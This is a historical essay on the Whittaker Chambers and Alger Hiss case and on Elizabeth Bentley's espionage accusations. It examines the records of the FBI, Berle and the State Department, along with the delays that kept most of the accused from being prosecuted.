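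It is hard to establish whether Chambers accused anyone of spying that night. A secretary typed up Berle's handwritten notes, and in 1943 the FBI made its own typed copy from hers. The originals went missing in about 1948. *The Berle Notes*, a page on a website that defends Alger Hiss, reports that an archivist found them after the historian Lewis Hartshorn wrote to the Roosevelt library in 2009. Chambers and many later historians had relied on the FBI's copy. Hartshorn points to several differences between the versions and argues that the FBI's changes make it look as though Berle was interviewing an "underground espionage agent". If he is right, that phrase is poor evidence of what Chambers told Berle.

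In his notes, Berle wrote "CP", for Communist Party, against several names, including those of Alger Hiss and his brother Donald. Chambers seems also to have told him about a man who was supplying secret information from the Aberdeen Proving Ground, the Army's weapons-testing site. That would be an allegation of espionage regardless of the notes' heading. According to Spartacus Educational, Chambers told Berle that Hiss was a spy, but its account also quotes the historian John Fleming, who thinks Chambers described a Communist cell and did not yet call it an espionage team. Berle probably heard that a number of named officials were secret Communists and that some secrets were reaching Moscow, but not a clear statement that Hiss was passing them.

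In December 1950 Berle gave a much weaker version by telephone to Chester Lane, the lawyer preparing Hiss's motion for a new trial. Lane recorded the call the same day in *The Berle Memorandum* (Lane, 1950). Berle told him that Chambers had seemed honest but could not stand up to questioning and generally came across as a crackpot. According to Berle, Chambers started by calling people Communists, which was why Berle wrote "CP", but by the end he meant only that the Party had tried to interest such people in its point of view.

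Lane probably took this down accurately, but Berle was speaking eleven years after the event, when his failure to act had become a public embarrassment. His explanation also depends on when he wrote the notes. He told Lane that he made them during the conversation, so they could include claims that Chambers later abandoned. Chambers remembered them as a summary made at the end of the night, in which case "CP" was his final position. Nobody else's account settles this. In 1941 Berle told the FBI he was afraid that Soviet agents were looking for Chambers, which suggests that he took Chambers more seriously than he later admitted.

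### Why Berle kept the names to himself

Roosevelt had directed that espionage matters be referred to the FBI in June, ten weeks before Chambers came to dinner. Webb (2005), in *Intelligence Liaison between the FBI and State, 1940–44*, describes the directive as a clear defeat for the State Department after three years of rivalry with the FBI. It asked department heads to have their "investigative agencies" refer such information, which didn't strictly cover a diplomat's conversation with a guest on his lawn. But the purpose of the order was clear enough, and Berle doesn't seem to have used the technicality as an excuse.

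On 3 September 1948, an FBI agent named Carson interviewed Berle to clear up his recent testimony to Congress, which had implied that he told the FBI about Chambers in 1939. Berle withdrew the implication. He could not recall, and had no record of, any conversation with the FBI about Chambers before March 1941. He told Carson that he had not felt free to pass the story on because Chambers did not want the FBI to have it, particularly if that meant revealing the source, and had indicated that he would not back it up.

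Chambers's fear of prosecution makes Berle's explanation believable, but it isn't a very good excuse. Berle could have passed on the names without the source, or gone back to Chambers and asked again. When FBI agents visited Chambers in 1942, it took one telephone call between him and Berle to get the story released. Chambers claimed he had expected an investigation from the start. By then, both men had reasons to remember the evening in a way that blamed the other.

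When Levine took Chambers to see Berle in September 1939, Berle had access to the President but no particular responsibility for spies. By Webb's dates, another Assistant Secretary, George Messersmith, still handled intelligence matters for the State Department, and Berle, whose broad portfolio included Latin America, inherited that work only in February 1940. This suggests that Berle's silence in 1939 was not a failure to do his job, although several writers describe him as the President's adviser on internal security.

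After February 1940, Berle had that responsibility. He became the State Department's regular link with J. Edgar Hoover and got on with him unusually well. Hoover sent him large numbers of documents, and Berle defended the FBI's new Latin American service against its rivals in the Army and in his own department. So the old feud between the State Department and the FBI can't explain why he still did not give Hoover the names. His temperament may have contributed. Berle was a strong civil libertarian who complained in his diary about "this infernal counterespionage" and feared that officials would use it hysterically.

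Berle may also have told Roosevelt about Chambers's allegations. Fleming says that he did, and that Roosevelt swore and dismissed them as nonsense. Ehrman also thinks Roosevelt made it clear that he did not want to hear about Soviet espionage. Neither provides a contemporary record of such a conversation, so it's uncertain how much Roosevelt heard.

### How the lead reached the FBI

In December 1948, just after Hiss's indictment, Hoover wanted to know why the FBI had taken so long to interview Chambers. D. M. Ladd, one of his senior officials, went through the files and on December 29 sent him an eight-page chronology, which the CIA has published. It is useful because Ladd was answering a hostile question from his director and could not easily leave out the embarrassing parts.

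The FBI first came across Chambers in August 1938, when a witness told a congressional committee about a short story he had written for a Communist magazine. In the autumn of 1940 an informant reported that Ludwig Lore, a former Communist who was in touch with the FBI, knew of a man who had been a high officer in the Soviet secret police. Headquarters told its New York office to make every effort to identify him. The man was Chambers, but nobody in the FBI knew this, and the description greatly exaggerated his rank.

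On 28 February 1941, Berle asked the FBI to have someone contact him about Chambers. The FBI had a card on Chambers that listed him as an alleged Communist and a former editor at the *Daily Worker*, the Party's newspaper. An official named Foxworth reported to Hoover on 3 March: "We are not conducting any investigation and I have accordingly informed Mr. Berle." Berle seems not to have mentioned that he had interviewed Chambers, and Foxworth did not find out why Berle was interested.

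A week later Berle telephoned to say he was afraid the Russians were looking for Chambers. Krivitsky had died exactly a month earlier, which probably explains Berle's alarm. Foxworth's colleagues filed the note of the call and did nothing about it. When the note resurfaced in September 1948, it prompted a memorandum to all the FBI's assistant directors about what it meant to initial a document.

In March 1941 the FBI was looking for an unnamed Soviet agent in New York and spoke by telephone with an Assistant Secretary of State about a named one, but it didn't connect the two. When agents interviewed Lore in May, he refused to identify the man. He told them that an intermediary had asked Hoover months earlier for a guarantee of immunity and that Hoover had refused, but Hoover did not remember this. Lore also claimed that a friend of the man's had given Roosevelt a list of Communists in the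 government, and that it had sat on the President's desk for weeks. Lore was wrong about the man's career in the secret police, so his story about Roosevelt needs caution too.

In August 1941 Lore finally gave Chambers's name. On the 18th, FBI headquarters ordered a detailed but "highly discreet" inquiry into his background, after which it would consider interviewing him. Chambers was by then an editor at *Time* and easy to reach by telephone at his office, but the inquiry took until 4 March 1942. During that time, a Washington reporter named Allen gave the FBI the names of three alleged Soviet agents, which he had got from a confidential source. Agents immediately opened cases on all three and went back to Allen twice to ask who the source was. In January he conceded that his source's initials were W.C.

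Two FBI agents interviewed Chambers on 13 May 1942, more than thirty-two months after the dinner. He told them he had already given everything to Berle in September 1939, and telephoned Berle at home to ask whether he could repeat it. Berle apparently agreed. The FBI did not know about the 1939 meeting until this interview.

### What the FBI did with the names

By Ladd's count, the FBI was already investigating 21 of the people Chambers mentioned in 1942, as well as two Soviet organisations, the trading company Amtorg and the Tass news agency. It opened five new cases. It later began investigating two more people because of information from elsewhere, although it already had Chambers's statements about them in its files.

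The figure of twenty-one suggests that Chambers had little to add by 1942, so the delay may have done the FBI less harm than one might think. But an open file could mean very little, and Chambers had known many of these people personally, so his information should have raised the priority of old cases. Ladd only counts the cases, so it is unclear how often it did.

The FBI had good reason not to act on some of the people Chambers mentioned. Two were dead. Another was Gertrude Schildbach, the agent who had helped to kill Ignace Reiss, and nobody had suggested she was in the United States. But the FBI also took no action on an unnamed man in the trade agreements section of the State Department, whom Chambers had described as "connected" with the Communist underground. This was Julian Wadleigh, who later admitted giving Chambers documents while working at the State Department. Ladd explained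 that Chambers had been less definite about him than about others. In London, a surname and a department had been enough to find King in a day. The FBI had no surname for Wadleigh, but it knew his section and could have asked Chambers for more.

Chambers made the agents' work harder by playing down his own part. He told them he had been a kind of "morale officer" who guided recruits in Party policy, and denied any direct connection with the Soviet secret police. The denial was arguably true, since his network belonged to the GRU, the military intelligence service, but he left out his work as a courier. Agents who believed him would have taken him for a political organiser who knew some Communists in government.

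The FBI did follow up one lead carefully. By December 1942 its New York office had identified Chambers's former superior, "Peter", as J. Peters, the author of a Communist Party manual on organisation. Chambers was then in bed with heart trouble, and agents had to wait until 5 March 1943 to see him. They had five minutes with him, and he confirmed the identification from a photograph.

The FBI collected Berle's notes that June, forty-five months after he wrote them. Ladd found them "very sketchy and disjointed", and the FBI put copies in Chambers's file.

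Under the heading "Delinquencies", Ladd listed four failures and offered an excuse for each:

1. In March 1941 the FBI did not press Berle for what he knew. It may have thought it undesirable to press an Assistant Secretary of State who had not volunteered anything.
2. The background inquiry of 1941–42 took too long. Ladd blamed a general slackness in the field offices around the time of Pearl Harbor, though the attack came nearly four months into a delay of six and a half.
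3. After interviewing Chambers in May 1942, the FBI waited thirteen months to get Berle's notes. The agents thought that Chambers had just told them the same things.
4. When it got the notes in June 1943, it did not ask Berle to explain them. Ladd doubted that he would have remembered much after nearly four years.

The first excuse is the most interesting because it concerns rank. Berle had raised the subject himself, so asking him one more question would hardly have been an imposition. The fourth is weak because the FBI's own delays accounted for much of the time in which Berle could have forgotten. Ladd's question was also fairly narrow. He asked why the FBI had been slow to get the information and said much less about whether anyone had used it properly once it arrived.

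### Chambers talks again, 1945 and 1946

On 20 March 1945 Raymond Murphy, a State Department security officer, visited Chambers in Maryland. Alger Hiss had just been to the Yalta conference with Roosevelt, and that spring he would be secretary general of the San Francisco conference that set up the United Nations. Murphy (1945), in *Chambers, March 1945*, wrote that Chambers spoke "from personal knowledge, not hearsay". Chambers named three top leaders of the Washington underground in order of importance: Harold Ware (an agricultural official who had died in about 1935), the lawyer Lee Pressman, and Hiss. He described Hiss as charming and completely sincere.

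In this version, the group's members were mainly meant to rise as high as they could in government and shape laws to suit the Party, though Chambers added that they had "disclosed much confidential matter". He also understood that two other State Department men, Noel Field and Laurence Duggan, told a Communist agent whatever she wanted to know.

FBI agents questioned Chambers in May and again in July. Craig (2001, *The Hiss-Chambers Controversy*) thinks he told them little that he had not already told Berle. But other people were now supplying information. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk who defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa that September, had heard of an agent who was an assistant to the American Secretary of State, and the FBI soon decided that this must be Hiss. Bentley gave her statement two months after Gouzenko defected.

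Murphy spoke to Chambers again on 28 August 1946. *Chambers, August 1946* (Murphy, 1946) reports that Chambers insisted this time that the group did not exchange secret documents. He thought it "far more important and cunning" than a spy ring because its members could influence policy from inside their departments, and he said Hiss's job had been to "mess up policy".

The State Department could not prove that Hiss was a Communist or a spy, but it suspected him enough to force him out in December 1946, seven years and three months after Berle first heard his name from Chambers. A few weeks later, Hiss became president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The department had removed him quietly, much as the Foreign Office might have removed Maclean in 1940. The man at Aberdeen seems to have kept his job until 1948.

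### August 1948

John Cronin, a priest active in anti-Communist work, passed Murphy's latest memorandum to a newspaper reporter, who passed it to an investigator for the House Committee on Un-American Activities. In March 1948 the investigator asked Chambers to testify. According to Craig, Chambers begged to be left out of it. By July the committee had Bentley, who was eager to talk, and it subpoenaed Chambers because it wanted somebody to support her.

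On 3 August Chambers testified that Hiss had belonged to a secret Communist group in Washington. Hiss demanded to be heard, and on 5 August he denied ever having been a Communist or knowing anyone called Whittaker Chambers. He was so convincing that most of the committee wanted to drop the subject. Richard Nixon, then a first-term congressman, offered to take over the inquiry. Nixon had already learned about Hiss from Cronin.

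The committee brought Hiss and Chambers together on 17 August. The appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Hiss* (Chase, 1950) reproduces much of the transcript. Hiss asked Chambers to open his mouth wider, because the man he remembered had notably bad teeth. He eventually identified Chambers as George Crosley, a freelance writer. Hiss said he had sublet Crosley an apartment in 1935, included an old Ford in the deal, and received a rug as part of the rent. Chambers answered that he had stayed in the apartment because he and Hiss were both Communists.

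Hiss's defenders have some evidence that Chambers used the name Crosley. Chambers told the committee that he had not, to his knowledge, called himself that. *Hiss and Chambers*, another page on the pro-Hiss website, reports that he later conceded it was possible, and that a publisher named Samuel Roth swore Chambers had wanted to use "George Crosley" as a pen name. Hiss's lawyers did not call Roth because he had been convicted of distributing *Ulysses*. Roth's story would make Hiss's slowness to recognise Chambers easier to believe, but it has no bearing on what Chambers produced next.

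### The package in Brooklyn

Witnesses before a congressional committee cannot be sued for slander over their testimony, so Hiss challenged Chambers to repeat the charge elsewhere. Chambers did so on the radio programme *Meet the Press*, and Hiss sued him. Hiss's lawyers then demanded any papers Chambers had that supported his accusations.

When Chambers left his network in 1938, he gave a package of documents and microfilm to his wife's nephew in Brooklyn, who hid it in a disused dumbwaiter without knowing what was in it. In November 1948 Chambers testified for the first time that Hiss had been a spy, and fetched the package. On 17 November he handed over forty-three typewritten documents and four pencilled notes. The notes were in Hiss's handwriting, and the typed pages were copies of confidential State Department papers from the first months of 1938. He kept back five rolls of microfilm,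 which he hid in a hollow pumpkin on his farm. According to Ehrman, he gave them to the committee in December, but Judge Chase puts both deliveries on the same day. Two of the rolls were developed and showed State Department documents.

The package had been in Brooklyn on the night Chambers dined with Berle, but he seems not to have mentioned it to Berle, the FBI agents or Murphy. With it, Berle could have given the FBI recent papers in an official's own handwriting in 1939, as well as the word of a former Communist. But the package would also have proved that Chambers had been a spy, so he was unlikely to hand it over without the immunity he had wanted from the President.

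### Why the charge was perjury

On 15 December 1948, Hiss swore to a federal grand jury in New York that he had never given State Department documents to Chambers. He also testified that he thought he could definitely say he had not seen Chambers after 1 January 1937. The grand jury indicted him the same day for lying on both points. Both statements were false if Hiss had supplied Chambers with the documents from 1938.

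Prosecutors could not charge Hiss with espionage because the time limit had passed. The limit for most federal crimes was then three years, so for documents passed in early 1938 it ran out in about the spring of 1941. Berle first contacted the FBI about Chambers on 28 February 1941, when perhaps a month remained. By the time agents interviewed Chambers in 1942, it was too late to prosecute Hiss for anything Chambers had seen him do. Prosecutors were eventually able to charge Hiss only because he testified in 1948 and, in the jury's view, lied.

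A perjury conviction also required more than one witness's uncorroborated word, as Chase explains. The government needed a second witness, or independent proof of facts inconsistent with the defendant's innocence. However detailed Chambers's account of his fortnightly visits to Hiss's house was, he needed the papers to corroborate it. By the time of the appeal, Hiss's side conceded that the handwriting was his and that all but one of the typed documents came from a Woodstock typewriter that he and his wife had owned.

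He argued that they had given the machine to their maid's family in December 1937, before anyone typed the copies. The maid and her sons supported this, although their evidence meant the handover could have been in the spring of 1938. Somebody might also have typed the pages later from stolen originals. Chase accepted that this was possible and held that it was for the jury to decide.

### How Chambers's denials damaged him

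Chambers was a poor witness in one important respect, which was that he had repeatedly denied or played down the espionage he now described.

| Date | Audience | What Chambers told them |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Berle | Alger and Donald Hiss were Communists; some secrets were probably reaching Moscow |
| May 1942 | FBI | He himself had been a "morale officer" in the Party underground |
| March 1945 | State Department | Hiss was one of three top underground leaders; members disclosed confidential matter |
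| August 1946 | State Department | The group was not a spy ring and did not exchange secret documents |
| August 1948 | House committee | Hiss was a Communist, but had not engaged in espionage |
| November 1948 | Lawyers in Hiss's lawsuit | Hiss had given him State Department documents until early 1938 |

Chambers was fairly consistent for nine years in saying that Hiss was a Communist, but his later claim that Hiss was also a spy was a serious change to his story. The page *Hiss and Chambers* describes an earlier change as well. It says Chambers told Berle only that Hiss was the kind of person the Communists would have liked to have, and didn't call him a Communist until August 1948. That version relies on what Berle said years later, and it doesn't fit the "CP" in Berle's notes or Murphy's 1945 memorandum, which places Hiss near the top of the underground.

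Chambers seems to have become less open about espionage before he became more open. *Poland 1939, Spain 1936, Washington 1948* (2014), on a website devoted to him, suggests that the response in 1939 disappointed him and that he answered later questions less and less openly. His fear of prosecution would have had the same effect. Both explanations are more favorable to him than the idea that he invented the spying in 1948, which is hard to sustain unless he also forged the papers.

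The defence could also challenge Chambers on when he left the Party. He told Murphy in both interviews that he had left at the end of 1937, before the date of any of the typed documents, but Reuben (2002), on the pro-Hiss site, notes that he later testified to February or March 1938. A change that makes his testimony fit the documents looks bad, but the dates in Murphy's memoranda are generally unreliable. The first memorandum says Chambers tried to persuade Hiss to leave the Party in early 1935, long before Chambers himself left, while the second dates this to early 1938. Chambers or Murphy was evidently careless about dates, so the discrepancy proves less than the defence wanted.

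Chambers had changed his story, so he too could be charged with perjury. Craig thinks he had clearly lied under oath several times. According to VQR, a literary quarterly, Nixon and the committee worked openly to get the grand jury to indict Hiss and leave Chambers alone, and the jury indicted Hiss by a majority of one.

At the trial, which began on 1 June 1949, the defence attacked Chambers more than it attacked the documents. He was an admitted spy who had denied in August that Hiss was a spy, and he had got many details wrong after ten years. This approach nearly worked, and on 8 July the jury deadlocked, eight to four for conviction.

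The second trial opened in November under a different judge, who let each side bring in more evidence. The prosecution called Hede Massing, another former Soviet agent, who testified that in 1935 she and Hiss had competed to recruit Noel Field. Craig points out that she had not mentioned this to the House committee's investigators in September 1948, although they asked her about Field at length, and he suspects that she invented it. His doubt seems fair, but the main corroboration was the typed copies and handwritten notes, which did not depend on her testimony.

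The jury convicted Hiss on both counts on 21 January 1950, ten years and four months after the dinner at Berle's house. The judge sentenced him to five years, an appeal court upheld the verdict that December, and he served forty-four months. He maintained that Chambers had committed "forgery by typewriter", but most historians now think Hiss was a Soviet source.

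## Why did Elizabeth Bentley's accusations lead to a large investigation and almost no convictions?

Elizabeth Bentley had no documents to support her account, but in most other respects she was a better informant than Chambers, whose hidden papers did more to convict Hiss than anything he remembered. She had stopped working as a courier less than a year before she described that work, she had served two groups of officials, and the FBI believed her almost at once. Hoover wrote to the White House the day after her first long interview, whereas the FBI had waited thirty-two months for the names Chambers gave to Berle. Yet only two of the dozens of people she named went to prison, neither for espionage.

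### August to November 1945

Bentley first visited the FBI in August 1945, at its office in New Haven, Connecticut. She told the agent in charge very little and seems to have been trying to find out what the FBI knew about her. In *The Secret World of American Communism*, a collection of Moscow documents with commentary in the Stalin Digital Archive, the historians Harvey Klehr, John Haynes and Fridrikh Firsov date her defection to this visit. But she did not describe her own spying until November, so she was largely responsible for the delay.

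In September she arrived drunk at a meeting with Anatoly Gorsky, the NKVD's chief in Washington, who was First Secretary at the Soviet embassy under the name Gromov. She called him and his colleagues gangsters and hinted that she might go to the FBI. Gorsky proposed getting rid of her, but Moscow told him to be patient. Then Louis Budenz, the editor of the *Daily Worker*, broke with the Communist Party. He knew Bentley's name and that she was a spy, so she had reason to fear he would tell the FBI first. On 7 November she went back to the FBI and told agents about her career as a courier.

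The next day, Hoover sent a letter by special messenger to Brigadier General Harry Vaughan, President Truman's military aide. The letter, which the CIA has published, lists fourteen people, beginning with Silvermaster and Harry Dexter White, a senior Treasury official. The others include Victor Perlo, the former White House assistant Lauchlin Currie, five people who worked or had worked for the Office of Strategic Services, and Charles Kramer, who had worked for a senator. According to the historians' commentary in the Stalin Digital Archive, Chambers had given Kramer's name to Berle in 1939, so the government could have started investigating him six years earlier.

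Hoover credited the information to his bureau's "investigative operations", although Bentley had come forward on her own. He was more careful about what it proved, writing that it was "impossible to define exactly how many of these people had actual knowledge" of where their information went. Some of them might have thought they were only helping Silvermaster, a fellow official.

Agents went on questioning Bentley for the rest of the month, and on 30 November she signed her 108-page statement.

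### How many people did she name?

Writers give totals for Bentley's accusations that range from about forty to about 150. They are mostly counting different things.

| Total | Whom it includes |
|---|---|
| 14 | The people in Hoover's letter of 8 November 1945 |
| 37 | Federal employees among the people she named in her FBI interviews |
| 41, or "more than forty" | People she identified as sources of information |
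| More than 80 | Americans she accused of spying, over all her years as a witness |
| About 150 | Everyone she mentioned to the FBI, including Russians and people on the edge of the story |

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History takes the figure of forty-one from Bentley's signed statement. The book in the Stalin Digital Archive describes the "more than forty" as government employees. This is probably slightly imprecise, since her contacts also included people outside government, such as Mary Price, who had been secretary to the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann. The total of more than eighty presumably adds couriers and other go-betweens.

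The largest total is the most misleading because the FBI was counting names, including those of some people Bentley had not accused of anything. Forty-one is the fairest number to compare with the two people who went to prison.

### Surveillance and a double agent

About 250 FBI agents worked on the case. They followed suspects, tapped their telephones and intercepted their mail. They were watching White before the end of November. The FBI's main file on the investigation grew to 162 volumes.

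The FBI needed to catch a source handing papers to a Soviet officer, which would have been much better evidence than Bentley's recollection of a similar meeting in 1943. So it asked her to stay in contact with Soviet intelligence and report back, in effect as a double agent. On 21 November she met Gorsky, whom she had known only as "Al", in New York. By following up this meeting, the FBI identified Al as the Soviet embassy's First Secretary, whom it already suspected of heading the NKVD in North America.

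This was a success, but Gorsky left for Moscow on 7 December, and the FBI kept trying to use Bentley for about a year without getting any further. The plan had a weakness from the start, because the NKVD had taken away her sources during 1944. She had no reason to approach Silvermaster or Perlo, and either of them might have wondered why she was calling. Her one remaining connection was to Gorsky, with whom she had quarrelled two months earlier.

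### How Moscow found out

Hoover also told William Stephenson, who ran British intelligence in the Western Hemisphere, and Stephenson told London. At SIS, the news reached Kim Philby, the officer in charge of work against Soviet espionage, and he passed it to Moscow.

Moscow ordered its officers in America to break off contact with the sources Bentley knew, deny any connection with her, destroy documents and lie low. It recalled Gorsky and others who had been close to her. Gorsky had run Philby and the other Cambridge moles from London until early 1944, so Philby was in effect rescuing his former handler. Before he left, Gorsky discussed killing Bentley by poison or other means, but every method seemed too messy or too likely to fail.

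Accounts differ on when the warning arrived. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates it to 4 December, four days after Bentley signed her statement, and believes Hoover had sent Stephenson a copy of that statement. In other accounts, Moscow shut down the network just as the FBI's surveillance was starting, which would put the warning in November. The earlier date seems more likely. Philby did not need the signed statement, because Bentley had given the main names on 7 November. If Moscow heard only on 4 December, Gorsky had only three days to receive his orders, discuss a murder and leave the country. But he probably would not have met Bentley on 21 November if he had already known that she was talking to the FBI. The warning probably reached him in the last nine or ten days of November, or at the very start of December.

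The evidence for what Philby passed on is second-hand and comes from the Soviet side. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer turned journalist, took notes in the service's archive on a report about Bentley by its head, Vsevolod Merkulov. The notes include a summary of what Philby told his handlers. Coldspur's *On Philby, Gouzenko, and ELLI* points out that one remark in them looks like Vassiliev's own comment rather than part of the report. This calls for caution about the details but casts little doubt on the warning itself.

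The museum plausibly argues that the warning gave Moscow time to prepare its sources for FBI interviews, which kept many of them from being charged. But Moscow's orders also halted much of Soviet intelligence work in America, which the museum says badly damaged Soviet intelligence in the early Cold War. Although the FBI never got the arrests it wanted, Bentley had stopped a good deal of spying within about a month of coming forward.

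### The obstacles to proof

On 21 October 1946 the FBI set out the case in a long memorandum on Soviet espionage in the government. To protect Bentley, the memorandum called her "Gregory" and avoided pronouns so that readers could not tell she was a woman. The FBI found her highly accurate but warned of "the difficulty of actually proving these activities" so long after the event. It had learned of the charges only in November 1945, and most of them concerned acts from years earlier.

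Bentley had kept no evidence that could make up for the lost time. She had passed on the Silvermasters' film undeveloped. When sources told her things aloud, she took shorthand notes, typed them up and passed those on too. She had been told to burn incriminating material or flush it down the toilet after use. The FBI did find the darkroom in the Silvermasters' basement, which was good evidence that she was telling the truth, but it was not illegal to own one.

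There was also hardly any money to trace, unlike in King's case, so the bank statements of nearly everyone on Hoover's list would probably have shown nothing odd. Bentley's sources mostly acted on their beliefs, and she could recall only one who received regular payments, because he was short of money for a time. She bought the others Christmas presents, chosen according to how useful each source was to the Russians. Some cost about $100.

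Most of what the Silvermasters had told Bentley about their sources would also be hearsay in court. Even if prosecutors could show that an official had given documents to Silvermaster, they would still have to show that the official knew where the documents were going. Hoover had identified this problem on the first day, and a year of surveillance did not solve it. Agents saw the suspects meet often, sometimes in what the memorandum calls very suspicious circumstances, but many were economists in neighbouring departments who would have known each other anyway.

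Records of Communist Party activity were not much help in checking her either, because her Soviet superiors had told her to stay away from the Party and her name had never featured prominently in its affairs. Moscow's own early records were no better. Vassiliev's notes on the NKVD's Bentley file, in *White Notebook No. 2*, show that the service asked the Comintern about her in November 1939. The Comintern, through which Moscow supervised foreign Communist parties, had never heard of her, although she had been a Party member for some years.

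Prosecutors could not use some of what the FBI collected. The Supreme Court had barred wiretapped conversations from federal trials in 1937, and in 1939 it extended the ban to evidence found because of a tap. Wiretaps could help agents understand a network, but they gave defence lawyers grounds to challenge the prosecution's evidence. Prosecutors also could not use the Venona cables, which later supported much of Bentley's story.

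The remaining option was a confession. King had confessed under questioning, and the FBI had obtained at least one confession the same way. In 1947 agents confronted Alexander Koral, an engineer for New York's Board of Education whom they had seen with a Soviet officer in 1941, and he admitted that he had been a courier. But King had been questioned within weeks, before anyone could warn him. By 1947 Bentley's contacts had had more than a year to consider what they would say, and most decided to say nothing.

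### The appointment of Harry Dexter White

Officials could move somebody out of a sensitive job without a conviction, but they found even this hard in White's case. White had joined the government in 1934. He was the chief American technical expert at the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which planned the International Monetary Fund, and by January 1946 he was Assistant Secretary of the Treasury. Both Bentley and Chambers had mentioned him to the FBI, and agents had already interviewed him once, in March 1942. Hoover later complained, in testimony in Time's *The White Case Record*, that White had spent more of the interview denouncing investigations of government employees than giving facts.

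The FBI followed its letter of 8 November with a report of about 71 pages on Soviet espionage, which covered White only briefly. It delivered the report to the White House on 4 December and sent it to several Cabinet officers. On 23 January 1946, eleven weeks after the letter, Truman nominated White as the first American executive director of the International Monetary Fund.

Hoover then had his staff compile a 28-page report on White alone. The covering letter is dated Friday, 1 February, and a messenger brought it to Vaughan on Monday. A Senate committee recommended White on Tuesday, and the Senate confirmed him on Wednesday, 6 February. Herbert Brownell (1953), a later Attorney General, complained that nobody had told the senators about the charges.

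In the letter, Hoover relayed information that White was "a valuable adjunct" to a Soviet network, and that Treasury documents went through intermediaries to the Silvermasters and to William Ludwig Ullmann, who photographed them. He later testified that the report drew on thirty reliable sources. How strongly they corroborated the accusation depends on what each source knew. Someone who could confirm that White was Silvermaster's friend did not necessarily know anything about secret papers.

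One part of the letter shows how such a count can mislead. Hoover wrote that a source high in the Canadian government expected the British and Canadians to support White for a top post at the Fund or the International Bank. The source apparently knew some of the charges against White and was worried about his loyalty. In November 1953 Canadian officials searched for the source and found a 1946 telegram from Peter Dwyer, who by 1953 was a senior adviser in Ottawa. Dwyer had told the FBI that White's appointment was a foregone conclusion. University of Toronto Libraries' *25 November 1953* describes a message in which the Canadians complained that Hoover's letter attributed things to them that could not have come from Dwyer, and said that all the security information they had ever had on White came from the Americans. The apparent foreign warning about White was therefore probably, at least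 in part, the Americans' own information coming back to them.

Senior officials took the February report seriously. According to Hoover's testimony in Time, Attorney General Tom Clark told him on 21 February that Truman should personally tell White not to serve. The next day, Clark and Hoover had lunch with Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson. Vinson did not want White at the Fund or still at the Treasury, but he thought White could force the President to sign the commission because the Senate had confirmed him. Hoover told them that they could not make the evidence public without exposing confidential sources.

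They agreed to put three choices to Truman:

- He could dismiss White and make no statement.
- He could send for White, tell him that he had changed his mind and ask him to resign.
- He could sign the commission, have the FBI continue its investigation, and have the Treasury control who else got jobs at the Fund and the Bank.

Clark told Hoover on 26 February that he had seen President Truman and that there would be an effort to remove White, though Clark doubted it would work. He expected White to take the job and to be surrounded by carefully chosen people who were not security risks. He also said that Truman was interested in continuing the surveillance. Hoover replied that the FBI would carry on if Truman wanted it to.

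On 30 April Truman accepted White's resignation from the Treasury "with regret" and told him he would add distinction to his career in his new position. White started at the Fund the next day.

### What Truman, Brownell and Hoover said in 1953

White's appointment became a public scandal seven years later, when Brownell, a Republican in President Eisenhower's Cabinet, used it to attack the Truman administration. In a speech in Chicago on 6 November 1953, he claimed that White "was known to be a Communist spy by the very people who appointed him". Truman first replied that White had been fired when officials found him disloyal, but he soon had to withdraw this. According to a radio script in the Marist Archives, he admitted that White had resigned, and the broadcaster added that White had done so because of his health.

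On 16 November Truman explained more fully. The Harvard Crimson's *Truman Says White Kept to Aid FBI Check* (1953) reports him as saying that the FBI's report had reached him on 6 February, the day the Senate voted, and that he had kept White on to avoid alerting other suspects. In a newsreel in the WPA Film Library, he told the public that hundreds of agents were then working on the case and that any unusual action over the appointment might have revealed the investigation. Francis Walter, a Democratic congressman, had already claimed that Hoover was in on the plan.

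Hoover testified that any such agreement by the FBI would have been "inconceivable". He pointed out that others in the same investigation had lost their government jobs between March and September 1946 without objection from the FBI. Time also prints his argument that the FBI would not have sent its reports to so many departments if it had wanted to run the case purely as an intelligence operation. As for surrounding White with safe colleagues, his close associate Frank Coe became secretary of the Fund in June 1946, a few weeks after White arrived. Coe stayed until December 1952, when the Fund dismissed him after he refused to answer a Senate committee's questions.

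All three men had reputations to protect. Hoover's testimony gives Truman some support, because Clark had told him in February 1946 that the President wanted the surveillance to continue. Truman therefore did not invent this reason in 1953. But in Hoover's account, the officials first wanted to get rid of White and settled for watching him when they thought they could not. The plan also depended on secrecy, but Moscow had warned its people by early December 1945, so there was probably nobody left to alert by the time Truman read the report. Truman and Hoover could not have known that.

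None of this explains why Truman nominated White. He may have known nothing about the charges in January, as he implied, but his staff had received Hoover's letter in November. The letter went to a military aide, and White had only one line in its list of fourteen, so perhaps nobody connected it with an economic appointment. This would be an ordinary failure, like the FBI's failure to connect its two leads to Chambers in March 1941.

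Brownell overstated the FBI's case when he called it an "established fact" that White was a spy. In 1946 the FBI had an accusation and a lot of supporting circumstances, but no proof that would stand up in court. Brownell made a better argument in the Senate hearing, where he said that "Government employment is a privilege, not a right", and that the government need not wait for a treason conviction before removing someone from a position of trust. Two years later Macmillan took nearly the opposite view in the House of Commons when he defended the Foreign Office's handling of Maclean. Brownell's rule would have kept White away from the Fund, but it would also have let officials end someone's career over an accusation that person could not see.

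Other people on Hoover's list also did well for a time. In March 1946 Silvermaster became chief economist of a division of the War Assets Administration. Perlo stayed at the Treasury until March 1947. Harold Glasser, another Treasury official whom Bentley had named, attended the Moscow meeting of foreign ministers that spring as an adviser to the American Secretary of State. According to Brownell's testimony in Time, someone sent Glasser a copy of the FBI's report on Perlo late in 1946. Brownell was making a partisan case and chose the worst examples, but this one is hard to excuse, because the administration was supposedly keeping suspects in place to protect a secret investigation.

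White left the Fund in 1947.

### The grand jury and the newspapers

In 1947 Clark put the case before a federal grand jury in New York, though he had little hope of indictments. Bentley testified several times before April 1948. The jurors charged none of her sources with espionage, and details of the secret proceedings began to leak.

Bentley took her story to the *New York World-Telegram*, which ran it on its front page from 21 July under headlines about a "Blond Queen", although her hair was brown. On 31 July she testified in public before the House Committee on Un-American Activities. Many journalists found her ridiculous, and A. J. Liebling of the *New Yorker* called her the "Nutmeg Mata Hari". Truman described the hearings as a "red herring".

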